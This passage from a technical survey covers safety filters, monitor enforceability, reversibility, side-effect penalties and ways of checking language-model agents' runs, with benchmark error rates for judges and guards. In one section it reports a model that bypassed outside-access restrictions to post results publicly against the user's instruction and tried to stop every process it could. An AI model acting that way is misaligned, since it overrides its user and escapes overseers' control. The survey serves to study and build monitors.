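If $h$ starts non-negative and every action meets this condition, $h$ stays non-negative, so checking one step ahead is enough. For the pressure tank, $h = 6 - p - r$ works. With $\gamma = 1$, the robot may wait until pressure 3 before closing the valve. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $h$ can fall by at most half in one step, so the robot has to close the valve at pressure 2, because waiting would reduce $h$ from 1 to 0. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the robot act earlier and more gently. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds the barrier from an existing safe set and provides a single setting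 similar to $\gamma$.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that no valid barrier can cover more than the largest safe set. Many cover much less. A reviewer should check that every state in a barrier's set has an action that satisfies the barrier condition. Current distance to the wall fails this test as a barrier, because a fast car has no action that keeps the distance from shrinking too quickly.

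Engineers often use these functions in a *safety filter*, which overrides an ordinary controller only when necessary. A filter based on $V$ should act only near the edge of the safe set. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) warns that a controller derived directly from $V$ never lets $V$ decrease, which makes it needlessly cautious far from danger.

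A *predictive* safety filter needs only a small region already known to be safe, rather than a large safe set. Before each action, it looks for a backup plan that would bring the system into that region afterwards. If it finds none, it blocks the action and follows the previous backup plan. For the tank, the backup is "close the valve now and wait", which takes one short simulation to check. The filter may reject a safe action because it hasn't found a backup in time, but it doesn't approve an unsafe one if its model is right.

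All these guarantees assume that the model covers the real dynamics and disturbances, and that the system can carry out the emergency action. They also depend on how accurate the sensors are. If the pressure gauge may read one unit too low, a reading of 3 could mean a pressure of 4, so the robot has to close the valve at a reading of 2.

### What a monitor can enforce

Computing the safe set doesn't help unless the monitor can control what happens next. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it just before it breaks a rule. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if three conditions hold:

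1. Whether a run obeys the rule depends on that run alone, not on what happens in other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing it does later can make it acceptable.
3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called *safety properties*. An example is "Send no messages after reading a file." The rule "Nobody is denied access forever" is not a safety property, because somebody who has waited any length of time might still get access later. Do-no-harm doesn't meet the second condition, and a monitor that stopped a robot after an injury would prevent it from healing the injury later.

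The conditions are necessary for enforcing a rule, but not sufficient. For example, "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but stopping the program at the ninth second doesn't enforce it, because time keeps passing. Schneider notes that the rule becomes enforceable if the wait is measured in the program's own steps instead of seconds.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) made this precise in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can block logins, but it can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request" because the passing of time breaks that rule, and the monitor can't prevent that. They prove that deciding whether a monitor can enforce a given rule is PSPACE-complete if a finite automaton can recognise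 violations, and that for some richer classes of rules, no algorithm can decide it.

The burst tank is a case of the second kind. A monitor that can only halt the robot can't prevent the burst, because the pressure rises even when the robot is stopped. The monitor must be able to close the valve itself. Basin and colleagues mention later models in which a monitor can insert and suppress actions, and a shield that replaces the agent's choice can do this too. So a reviewer should check which actions a monitor can take, as well as what it can detect.

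### Actions that can be undone

A designer who hasn't listed every harm can't compute a safe set, but can ask which actions are reversible. *On Reversing Actions* (Eiter, Erdem and Faber, 2007) separates action sequences that an agent can undo from "committed choices". An agent could carry out reversible actions freely and ask for approval before taking irreversible ones.

Testing whether an action is reversible is about as hard as planning, because any planning task can be turned into a reversibility test by adding two actions. The first takes the agent from a new state to the task's starting state, and the second returns it to the new state once the goal holds. The agent can undo the first action exactly when the task has a plan.

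Med and colleagues extended this work to actions with several possible outcomes. An action is *weakly* reversible if, after any outcome, the agent might be able to return to the original state. Deciding this is PSPACE-complete. An action is *strongly* reversible if the agent has a policy that always keeps a return possible and ends only in the original state. Deciding this is EXP-complete. If one policy must work for every state in which the agent might take the action, the problem is at least as hard, and its exact complexity is unknown.

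Testing actions one at a time for reversibility would mean covering every truck and every parcel separately. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026), in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, instead test whether general actions such as "load a parcel onto a truck" can be undone. No algorithm can do this for arbitrary conditions on the state. If the set of objects is fixed, the problem is solvable but may require exponential memory. It becomes easier (PSPACE-complete) if the same sequence of actions must undo the original action in every state, and NP-complete if that sequence must also be short.

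The last case is easier because the action and the steps that undo it can involve only facts in the action's precondition. The workshop robot can undo "shut the window" if the action requires the window to be open. If the action can also run when the window is already shut, no single sequence of steps always restores the earlier state, because the window ends up shut either way.

Reversibility is a poor substitute for a safety check. The workshop robot can reopen the window and switch the fan back on, but this doesn't help once the cleaner has breathed the fumes. In the tank example, waiting is the action that can't be undone. Many useful actions can't be undone either, such as giving a patient medicine. The definition of reversibility also requires a return to exactly the same state as before, so a delivery robot that can't recharge would fail the test every time it moved, because moving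 drains its battery.

### Penalties for side effects

Instead of forbidding irreversible actions, a designer can make an agent pay for them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is a *baseline* state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. A suitable weight stops a robot from breaking a vase to save a few steps but still lets it break eggs for an omelette.

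If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any change, even one that people want. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent took the dish off the belt because eating the sushi would have been irreversible.

The baseline can instead be what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent was penalized for as long as the real one stayed intact. It collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. Do-no-harm would forbid putting the vase back, because the vase survives if the agent leaves out that last action. It forbids lowering the beam back onto the trapped worker for the same reason.

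A *stepwise* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for removing the vase and has no reason to put it back. But a simple version misses delayed harm. If the agent puts an intact vase on the belt, the comparison at that step shows no damage because the vase hasn't broken yet. By the time it breaks, the baseline also starts with the vase on the belt, so it breaks there too.

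Krakovna and colleagues fix this with *inaction rollouts*. After each action, they simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing more, both from the actual state and from the baseline. The vase breaks in only one of these futures, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt. In the workshop plan, the same comparison puts the penalty on filling the bath, because after that step illness will follow if the agent does nothing more.

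To measure deviation, they use *relative reachability*, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each state:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\bigl(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\bigr).$$

$R(x;y)$ is 1 if the agent is already at $y$, 0 if it can't get there from $x$, and in between if getting there takes time. The agents in their small grid worlds then behaved as follows:

| Baseline | Sushi on its way to a customer | Vase about to fall off the belt |
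|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the sushi away | saves the vase |
| Doing nothing from the start | leaves the sushi alone | saves the vase, then puts it back |
| Doing nothing at this step, with rollouts | leaves the sushi alone | saves the vase |

A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, failed in a third test. It gave the maximum penalty both for pushing a box into a corner and for pushing it along a wall, so the agent took the shorter and more damaging route.

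Rollouts alone would miss the fire-door case if the designer compared only who is alive at the end. Without the alarm, the man dies whether or not the robot locks the door, and once the door is locked, the alarm makes no difference. Relative reachability detects the locking because it removes the last route to a state in which he survives. Computing this measure requires working out what the agent could still achieve, which is a planning problem. Krakovna and colleagues say their exact measure isn't practical beyond grid worlds.

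They also point out that "doing nothing" can be a bad standard of comparison. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills. The stepwise penalty therefore ignores coffee spilled while driving, because it would have spilled in the crash anyway. A large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty, making even a serious harm worthwhile to the agent.

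Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, applied the idea to planning with explicit facts and actions. They define side effects by what other agents can still do. In one example, a truck driving to a factory leaves oil in every cell it crosses, and animals can't enter those cells afterwards. The shortest route may cut the animals off from places they need, while a longer one may not. The method adds costs to the planning problem so that an ordinary cost-minimising planner finds a plan with few side effects. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* proves the correctness of three versions, which preserve facts, other agents' policies or other agents' goals. The designer must specify whose options count, without having to list every harm.

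### When the safe set is too small

Worst-case guarantees depend on which events the model allows, and a pessimistic model can forbid useful plans. The hot-water shield keeps the valve closed at level 95, although the level wouldn't change if water flowed in and out at 1 litre a second. If closing the pressure tank's valve may take three steps, the robot must give the order by pressure 3, and if it may take six, by pressure 0. If the designer can't rule out seven steps, no state with an open valve is safe, so nobody can use the tank.

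Schneider similarly points out that a monitor enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but may forbid harmless runs or, in the extreme case, all runs. Anyone reporting that a filter prevented every accident should therefore also report how often it intervened and how many of the blocked actions would have been harmless.

A worst-case safety requirement can be relaxed by allowing a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that estimates the risk of every action in every state and blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold. In a test where an agent could slip into lava, the agent kept its distance from the lava at thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, and learned to earn high rewards early with only a few accidents. An agent without a shield also learned the task reasonably well but had accidents throughout training.

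Such a threshold applies to each decision separately, but the risk accumulates over a run. If each of 100 decisions carries an independent 1% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 63%. A designer who wants to limit the risk of the whole run has to track how much of the allowed risk the agent has already used.

Better information can enlarge the safe set without adding risk. Suppose the tank's valve takes three steps to close when cold but only one when warm. A robot that doesn't know the temperature has to start closing the valve by pressure 3. If a reliable thermometer shows that the valve is warm, the robot can wait until pressure 5, as long as the valve can't cool down before then.

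## Plans and actions of language-model agents

Limits like these depend on a model of how the tank and its valve behave, and nobody has such a model for many of the plans that people now want to check. A *language-model agent* is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out, and gives the model the result. Its actions are mostly *tool calls*, which are requests to other software, such as "move this folder" or "send this email". Any plan it writes is ordinary text.

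### When nobody has written down what the actions do

Suppose an office agent has to free space on a company's file server. It moves the old database backups to a folder called "temp", then switches off the nightly backup, which takes up the most room. At midnight a scheduled job empties "temp", and the company has no backups left. As in the workshop example, neither step does harm by itself, and the harm occurs only when another event happens after the agent has finished.

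The workshop's inspector had a list of facts, effects and events, but the checker here has to find out what the actions do. The description of the "move" tool covers moving files but omits the midnight job, which belongs to another program, so a simulation based on the tool descriptions ends with the backups safe in "temp". This problem is in addition to the search among sub-plans, which is as hard as before.

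If it is unknown whether each of $k$ effects exists, up to $2^k$ models fit the available information, just as $k$ unknown facts allow up to $2^k$ starting states. A checker can at least list the unknown facts about a window and a fan, but its list of possible effects may omit the midnight job because nobody has thought of it.

Counterfactual runs are also harder to define. To find out whether the agent caused the loss, a checker could rerun the plan on a copy of the server without the step that moves the backups. It then has to decide whether to keep the agent's later calls the same or let the agent choose again after seeing a different result. Keeping the calls the same follows the definition of a sub-plan, but may test a sequence that the agent would never produce. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that even a replay of the original run may not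 contain the same actions, because of randomness and because engineers can't reconstruct the environment perfectly.

A language-model agent revises its plan as it acts, and a check of the old plan doesn't cover the new one. The checker must either check the plan again after every revision or check each action as it comes up, without knowing what will follow.

People use three main procedures to check such plans:

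| Procedure | Steps | Evidence for a reviewer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model judges | give the model the rule and the plan, or the run so far, and ask for a verdict | a verdict and a written reason | overlooks a harm, or objects to something harmless |
| A language model translates | turn the plan and the rule into formal logic, then run a model checker | formulas that others can inspect, and a counterexample if the check fails | gives a correct proof about the wrong model |
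| Software enforces written rules | test each action just before it runs | a log of the rules that applied | misses combinations that no rule describes |

In the backup example, a judge might guess that something empties folders called "temp". A check against a faithful translation of the tool descriptions would pass the plan, because the descriptions don't mention the midnight job. A rule such as "ask before deleting a backup" wouldn't apply, because the agent doesn't delete anything.

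### Asking a language model for a verdict

Early tests measured whether language models can follow a plan when the text states every precondition and effect. In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) asked models to give the position of the first impossible action in a plan, using 130 questions from 13 planning domains. GPT-4o answered 62% correctly, and o1-mini did best with 78%. The larger o1-preview answered only 26% correctly, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by one position. An ordinary simulator answers all these questions correctly in a fraction of a second.

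Those models are now old, and newer ones do much better on a similar but easier task. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked only whether each plan was valid. GPT-4o was right for 80.4% of plans and GPT-5 for 99.6%.

This doesn't show that GPT-5 could judge the backup plan, because the test problems state all their rules and the danger in the backup plan comes from something the text leaves out. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) offers a more relevant test, using records of agents doing office work, banking and travel booking. Nobody attacks these agents, but in some runs they make serious mistakes, such as sending a payment without confirming the recipient. The main test has 400 unsafe runs and 136 safe ones.

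Wang and colleagues tested both general models and specialised guard models, including the one from *ShieldAgent* (2025). The next table gives the error rates, with ShieldAgent's calculated from its reported accuracy and F1 scores.

| Judge | Unsafe runs passed | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 5.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.5% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.5% | 40.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17.0% | 15.4% |
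| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.3% | 11.8% |
| ShieldAgent | 19.5% | 74.3% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen-7B | 4.3% | 92.6% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 99.8% | 0% |

AgentDoG-Qwen-7B misses the fewest unsafe runs, but only because it flags nearly every run as unsafe. A guard's rate of missed harm means little without its false-alarm rate. The guards used their standard prompts, so they might do better if adapted to this task.

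False alarms matter more when unsafe runs are rare. If 10 out of 1,000 runs are unsafe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would flag about 249 runs at these rates. Only 9 of those would be unsafe, and someone would also have to read the other 240.

Real cases may also be harder than those in the test. Three people reviewed each candidate run, and Wang and colleagues kept only runs that all three accepted. This excluded the borderline cases, the 29% of candidates on which the reviewers disagreed.

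Giving the models more time to reason didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6's combined detection score was 79.1 without extended reasoning and 75.3 with the largest reasoning allowance. GPT-5.5's score fell from 73.0 at the low reasoning setting to 68.8 at the high setting.

A judge's written reason is weak evidence, even when its verdict is right. Wang and colleagues asked the models to identify the risky steps, to within three positions, and to classify each as one of five kinds of mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 46 out of 100, and people scored 82. A reviewer should therefore read the steps around the one a judge names.

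The judge also needs a precise rule. The judge's instructions in *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long computer tasks, count a run as unsafe if any step breaks the criterion for that case, even if the agent later asks for clarification. This rule resembles a dont-disturb constraint, which covers every moment of the actual run. The rule doesn't involve checking whether leaving out some steps would have avoided a harm.

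Another task from Kokel and colleagues comes closest to that question. It asked models to remove one action, or two neighbouring ones, from a plan that would still reach its goal without them. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, at 65%. For a twenty-step plan, a program can try all 39 possible removals. So if a formal model exists, it makes sense to leave this search to a program and use the language model for what the formal model omits.

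An agent may also recognise a danger and still not plan around it. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) tested agents that plan tasks in a simulated physical environment. The agents often failed to reject hazardous tasks, and a better language model improved their planning but hardly improved their awareness of danger. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a newer test with 1,350 hazardous tasks, in which many agents noticed hazards but didn't plan safely around them.

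### Translating the plan into logic

In the second procedure, the language model only translates. The verdict comes from a *model checker*, a program that tests whether every run of a formally described system satisfies a rule written in temporal logic.

Ramani and colleagues had the model do the translation in four steps. It turns each fact into a true-or-false variable, sets the starting values, and writes each action as an update that happens only if its precondition holds. A counter called *stage* keeps the actions in the right order. The model also writes the rule, here "eventually the goal holds". The checker NuSMV returns "valid" or "invalid", and if it can't read the translation, the result counts as "unknown".

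They also asked the same models for a direct verdict. Working back from the precision and recall they report gives these error rates, which leave out the unknown cases:

| Model and procedure | Unknown | Invalid plans approved | Valid plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct verdict | 0% | 2.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o, translation | 34.6% | 40% | 54% |
| GPT-5, direct verdict | 0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
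| GPT-5, translation | 6.9% | 0.7% | 6.7% |

Translation made both models less accurate, and GPT-4o did hardly better than a coin toss. GPT-5 failed to produce a usable translation for one plan in fifteen. It also wrongly rejected one in fifteen of the valid plans it did translate. The paper doesn't give the number of plans, so it's hard to say how precise the smallest rates are.

The comparison is a little unfair to translation, because each plan in the test has only one run. A language model can follow one run step by step, and so can a simple simulator. A model checker is most useful when a plan has many possible runs, for example because several agents can act in any order. A language model judging such a plan directly would have to consider billions of cases or find a shortcut. This experiment doesn't show which procedure is better for such plans.

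A proof is reliable only if the translation is accurate. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully matching what the plan was meant to do. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that proving something about a model with wrong preconditions or effects gives false assurance. The rule can also be wrong. Read literally, "eventually the goal holds" accepts a plan that reaches the goal and then undoes it, so a rule about the outcome should require the goal to hold at the end.

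A second translator may catch some of these errors. In *As You Wish* (2026), a paper on farm robots, one language model plans the mission and another writes the temporal-logic rules without access to the first one's work. The model checker SPIN then checks the plan against the rules. This makes it less likely that one misreading of the request affects both the plan and the rules, but it wouldn't help with the midnight job if neither model had information about it.

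The survey also describes NL2Spec, a tool that asks the user when a requirement is ambiguous. Other systems use translation for only part of the process. *U-Define* (2026) combines model checking with evaluation by a language model to check plans against constraints that users write in ordinary language. *VerifyLLM* (2025) uses temporal logic mainly as an intermediate step that makes a robot's plan easier to interpret and improve before the robot carries it out.

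A reviewer can test a translation by deleting a necessary step from the plan or reversing the rule. If the verdict doesn't change, the translation has probably lost something. The reviewer can also check the list of variables for omissions. In the backup example, a reviewer can find the gap without reading any formulas by noticing that there is no variable for the contents of "temp" after midnight.

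### Checking each action against written rules

The third procedure tests each action just before the agent carries it out, so it doesn't need a plan. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a language for writing these tests as rules. Each rule has a trigger (such as a payment), a condition (such as an amount above a threshold) and a response (such as asking the user to confirm). The language works for agents that run code, control robots or drive cars.

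Such a test is fast and exact if the software can read the values it needs. It can easily read the amount of a payment, but it can't easily tell whether a folder contains a company's only backups. To cover more of these cases, *ShieldAgent* retrieves the rules that apply to an action, then uses earlier examples and a set of tools to decide whether each rule's conditions are true. It detected 90.1% of violations in the paper's own tests on six web environments. On HINTBench it detected 80.5% of the unsafe runs but also flagged three-quarters of the safe ones, so good results on familiar websites may not carry over to other work.

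Rules that look for suspicious text can also raise alerts too early. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) contains 9,429 runs of coding agents, built from 127 incident patterns, and marks the step where each harmful run first goes wrong. A guard with 847 text patterns raised an alert in 86% of the harmful runs, but over three-quarters of its alerts came while the agent was still writing harmless code.

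The guard raised an alert in 86% of harmful runs, but the first alert came at the harmful step or within three steps after it in only 23% of those runs, compared with 24% for random timing. The guard therefore gave a well-timed alert in only about a fifth of all harmful runs. When a detector that analyzes the meaning of the code raised an alert, it was about four times as likely as the guard to get the timing right. However, no method combined good timing with high recall and few false alarms.

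A rule that checks each action separately also can't detect a harmful combination of actions. As with cumulative limits, the remedy is to add memory. *G-CARB* (2026) keeps a ledger of events in five categories, including privacy, financial actions and irreversible actions. Reading private data doesn't create an entry by itself, and neither does an action that the agent proposed but didn't carry out. The method aims to keep the average loss per run within a budget, so single runs can still exceed it.

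*ProbGuard* (2025) estimates the chance that the current run will end in a violation and can intervene before that happens. It describes situations by a few facts and learns from recorded runs how often one situation leads to another. Unlike a shield, which uses the worst case in a model, it can learn only from what the records contain. If the midnight job has never deleted a backup in any recorded run, the estimated risk of moving backups to "temp" will be too low.

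### Length, delay and spread

An agent's run may be hard to judge because it is long, because the harm comes long after its cause, or because many steps each contribute a little to the harm. *TRACE* (2026) describes signs of harm as sparse, delayed or diluted by harmless material, so that checks of single steps miss them. These difficulties often occur together, and few experiments separate them.

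The most direct evidence on how the length of a run affects checking comes from *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well language models judge the steps of agents that use tools. On the longest quarter of runs, accuracy at finding the first error fell more than accuracy at labelling single steps. The strongest models generally lost less accuracy than small open ones. But the study covers errors in general, not only harmful ones, and the longest runs may also contain the hardest tasks, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

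False alarms also add up over a run, as small risks do. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, each independently, will raise at least one false alarm in 21% of harmless 24-step runs and 87% of harmless 200-step runs. A judge good enough for short tasks can therefore be useless for long ones, even if its accuracy per step stays the same.

The best evidence on delay comes from a second test by Wang and colleagues. They cut each unsafe run just after its first risky action and mixed these fragments with parts of safe runs. As a judge, GPT-5.5 passed 14.5% of the full unsafe runs but 55% of the unsafe fragments. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure rose from 12.5% to 59.8%. Both models apparently relied heavily on later events, which a monitor can't see in time to intervene.

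Length can't explain this result, since the fragments are shorter than the full runs. But the cut also removes any later mistakes, and unsafe runs in the collection contain 2.3 risky steps on average. The judges also became more likely to call a run safe, and GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate fell from 40.4% to 13.0%. No study seems to have varied only the number of steps between a cause and its harm.

Such a study would have to choose how to measure the delay. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) uses two distances between untrusted material, such as an email from a stranger, and a later sensitive action: the number of steps between them and the number of links in the recorded chain that connects them. If an agent copies an account number from the email and pays into that account forty steps later, the payment is far from the email in steps but close in links. A monitor that looks only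 at the last ten steps would miss the connection. The paper also stresses that a short chain doesn't prove that the email influenced the payment.

The evidence is clearer that checks of single actions miss harm spread over several. *SciTrace* (2026) collected tasks in which a monitor had approved every tool call by a scientific agent, although GPT-4o judged the whole run unsafe. A check of the sequence caught 78.8% of these cases, with rates above 80% in biology, chemistry, medicine and materials science, but only 64.3% in information science, where the harm was more often a data leak. These figures depend on GPT-4o's verdicts being right, and they don't measure how many safe runs the sequence check would stop.

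*G-CARB* uses a more careful comparison, with 80 constructed data leaks and 240 similar runs without a leak. The harmless runs share some parts with the leaks, such as a private file that the agent reads but doesn't send, or a public message unrelated to the private data. So a judge can't succeed just by noticing a private file and a message in the same run. The experiments show that a large share of runs can be harmful even when only a small share of steps are, although these frequencies result from how the tests were built.

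Larger collections include *AgentHazard* (2026), with 2,653 tasks made of plausible steps whose harm often becomes apparent only over the whole run, and *ATBench* (2026), with 1,000 runs meant to include delayed risks. No study seems to have measured how well a judge of whole runs detects the same harm as it is divided into more and more steps, which is a different question from whether single-step checks miss spread-out harm.

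Someone choosing a judge can test it on variants of one run. To test the effect of length, they can add harmless work before the agent moves the backups. To test delay, they can add the same work between moving the backups and the midnight job. To test spread, they can have the agent move the backups one at a time. The harm stays the same, so if the verdict changes, the added steps are the likely reason. Each variant also needs a harmless twin, in which the nightly backup stays on, to show whether the judge has just become more likely to flag any run.

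### Stopping at the right moment

A monitor that can stop an agent also has to choose when to intervene. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) marks two points in each of 1,139 simulated runs. The first is the earliest sign of danger, such as a warning that some files are critical. The second is the step after which harm becomes irreversible, such as deleting the files without confirmation. An intervention is perfect if it comes at or after the first point but before the second, and the monitor identifies the right kind of risk.

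GPT-4o did best among 16 models, intervening perfectly in 40.7% of runs. It stopped 31.1% of runs too early and fewer than 1% too late. On average, the models stopped 46.6% of runs too early. Every run in the test eventually becomes dangerous, so the test can't measure how often a monitor would stop a run that stays safe throughout.

GPT-4o may also have come first partly because it was the main annotator of the two points in each run. Human checkers agreed with 90.4% of the annotations. The models tested are also fairly old, with GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro at the top, and a newer model might do better.

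Some early stops were reactions to particular words, but most had other causes. Sun and colleagues replaced terms such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones and ran the test again. Gemini 2.5 Pro had stopped 64% of the original runs too early, and the new wording moved 115 of its interventions into the right period. QwQ-32B had stopped almost as many runs too early, but only 27 of its interventions improved.

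Different definitions of good timing can reward opposite behaviour. *DreamGuard* (2026) reports that its guard, which carries a risk estimate from step to step, intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of runs on one test. A guard that stopped every run at the first step would score 100% on that measure. Felicia and colleagues give no credit for an alert before the first harmful step. That rule makes sense if harm builds up gradually, but if the first harmful step deletes a database, the best score goes to an alert that comes too late to prevent the deletion.

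The right measure depends on whether the agent can undo the first harmful step. If it can, stopping the agent just after that step may be better than interrupting a lot of useful work. If it cannot, the monitor has to either act earlier, with more false alarms, or ask the user before that step.

### From single actions to whole runs

Many safety controls for AI assistants check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and referring sensitive ones to the user. OpenAI reports that when its staff used an internal model that can work on its own for long periods, a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

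In one incident, a user told a model to share its results only on the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on were to post them publicly. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, bypassing restrictions on outside access to do so. A monitor could detect that breach without the user's instruction, but would need the instruction to determine that the results were meant to stay inside the company.

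OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It had found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, so it trained this model to follow them for longer. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run so far instead of a single action. If the run seems to be breaking one of the user's constraints or a safety boundary, the monitor can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue it.

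OpenAI tested the changes by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. These are the company's own findings, reported without counts or error rates. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and is still reducing unnecessary interruptions, which suggests false alarms were a problem.

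One of the "low-severity" cases was a command to stop every process that the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out. The case is harmless if judged by the final state, but serious under a rule about what the agent attempts. Readers of such a report therefore need to know whether its severity ratings count near misses.

As with the pressure tank, pausing the agent doesn't prevent a harm that will follow from steps already taken. If the monitor pauses the office agent after the backups are in "temp" and the nightly backup is off, the midnight job still runs, so the user has to move the files back before midnight.

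## Asking the planner for evidence that can be checked

So far the checker has done all the searching. But the planner may have a faster computer, or may have information about why it built the plan as it did, so a reviewer can require the planner to supply evidence that the plan meets the constraints. A weak checker can then approve plans that it could not have analysed alone.

Rejecting a plan this way is easy. For the seven-action plan that ends with the air off, the single line "air = off; leave out $V_x$, $V_y$ and $B$" is enough. Evidence that the eight-action version is permissible has to cover all 256 sub-plans.

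### A two-line proof

In the eight-action plan, the air can come on only if all four interlocks pass:

1. x is off or y is on.
2. x is on or y is off.
3. x is off or y is off.
4. x is on or y is on.

Two more lines prove that this can't happen:

| Line | Conclusion | Uses | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x is on | 4, 2 | if x were off, 4 would need y on, and 2 would then fail |
| 6 | contradiction | 5, 1, 3 | with x on, 1 needs y on, and 3 then fails |

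*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) uses the same four conditions to explain LRAT, a format in which satisfiability solvers can log their proofs. Each line of an LRAT log gives a new conclusion and a list of earlier lines, called *hints*. The checker assumes the conclusion is false and follows the hints in order. Each hint forces the value of one more variable, until the last hint is violated. The checker never has to search, so it can be a very small program. With DRAT, an older format, the checker has to find the useful lines itself.

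(A log for the whole plan also needs hints showing that the robot must keep the tests and the start-up routine and leave out $B$. It can still be two lines long.)

If NP and co-NP differ, as most researchers believe, some permissible plans have no such short evidence, however capable the planner is. If every permissible plan had evidence of polynomial length, in any format, that a computer could check in polynomial time, the do-no-harm check would be in NP. Because the check is co-NP-complete, NP would then equal co-NP.

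### How large a solver's proof can grow

A log records the solver's reasoning, so its length depends on how much work the solver did. Some of the largest examples come from mathematics. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that nobody can split the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. The computation took about two days on a cluster with 800 processor cores, and the proof filled almost 200 terabytes. They published a 68-gigabyte compressed version from which anyone can rebuild the full proof.

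*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of this result. Repeating the solution took 508 days of processor time, adding the hints took 871 days, and checking the log took 2,608 days. The hints increased the log from 175 to 389 terabytes. But the checker needed at most 67 megabytes of memory, so a computer with very little memory could run it. The proof in *Schur Number Five* (2017), about another problem of dividing numbers into groups, is over two petabytes in size and took 36 processor-years to check.

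Checking has since become faster. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) cites work in which checking an LRAT log took less time than solving the problem.

The length of a proof also depends on which steps the format allows. Suppose a harm is avoidable only if eleven robots can park in ten bays without sharing. This is impossible because there are more robots than bays, but a proof that uses only the kind of step shown above grows exponentially with the number of bays. If the format also allows adding inequalities, the proof is short. Let $x_{r,b}$ be 1 if robot $r$ is in bay $b$ and 0 otherwise. Every robot needs a bay, so the total of all the $x_{r,b}$ is at least 11, but no bay holds more than one robot, so the total is at most 10. A reviewer who receives an enormous log should therefore ask whether another format would shorten it.

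A valid log proves only that a formula has no satisfying assignment. According to *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024), people who rely on solver proofs of mathematical conjectures must still trust that the encoding, the program that produces it, and the verifier are correct. The paper adds that nobody can formally guarantee that the encoding is correct. For example, if someone encoded the misprinted version of Lindner and colleagues' hardness proof, where the action $G$ makes $b$ false instead of true, a solver could produce a valid proof that every plan built this way is permissible.

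### Proving that no plan avoids the harm

To prove that a harm was unavoidable under the Asimovian principle, the planner has to show that a planning task with the goal "finish without this harm" has no solution.

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, propose a certificate for such claims. It describes a set of states, and the checker verifies that

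1. the starting state is in the set,
2. no goal state is in the set, and
3. no action leads out of the set.

Membership in the set is therefore an invariant, like the condition that kept the tank from bursting, but this one keeps the agent from reaching any harmless ending. In Benninger's fourth puzzle, the program ran 4,194,304 sub-plans to approve a plan that ended with an unavoidable train crash. Suppose the player starts too far from the track to clear it before the train passes at time 1. The set can then consist of the starting state and every later state in which the train has crashed. The train crashes whatever the player does first, and no later action undoes the crash, so this short argument covers action sequences of any length.

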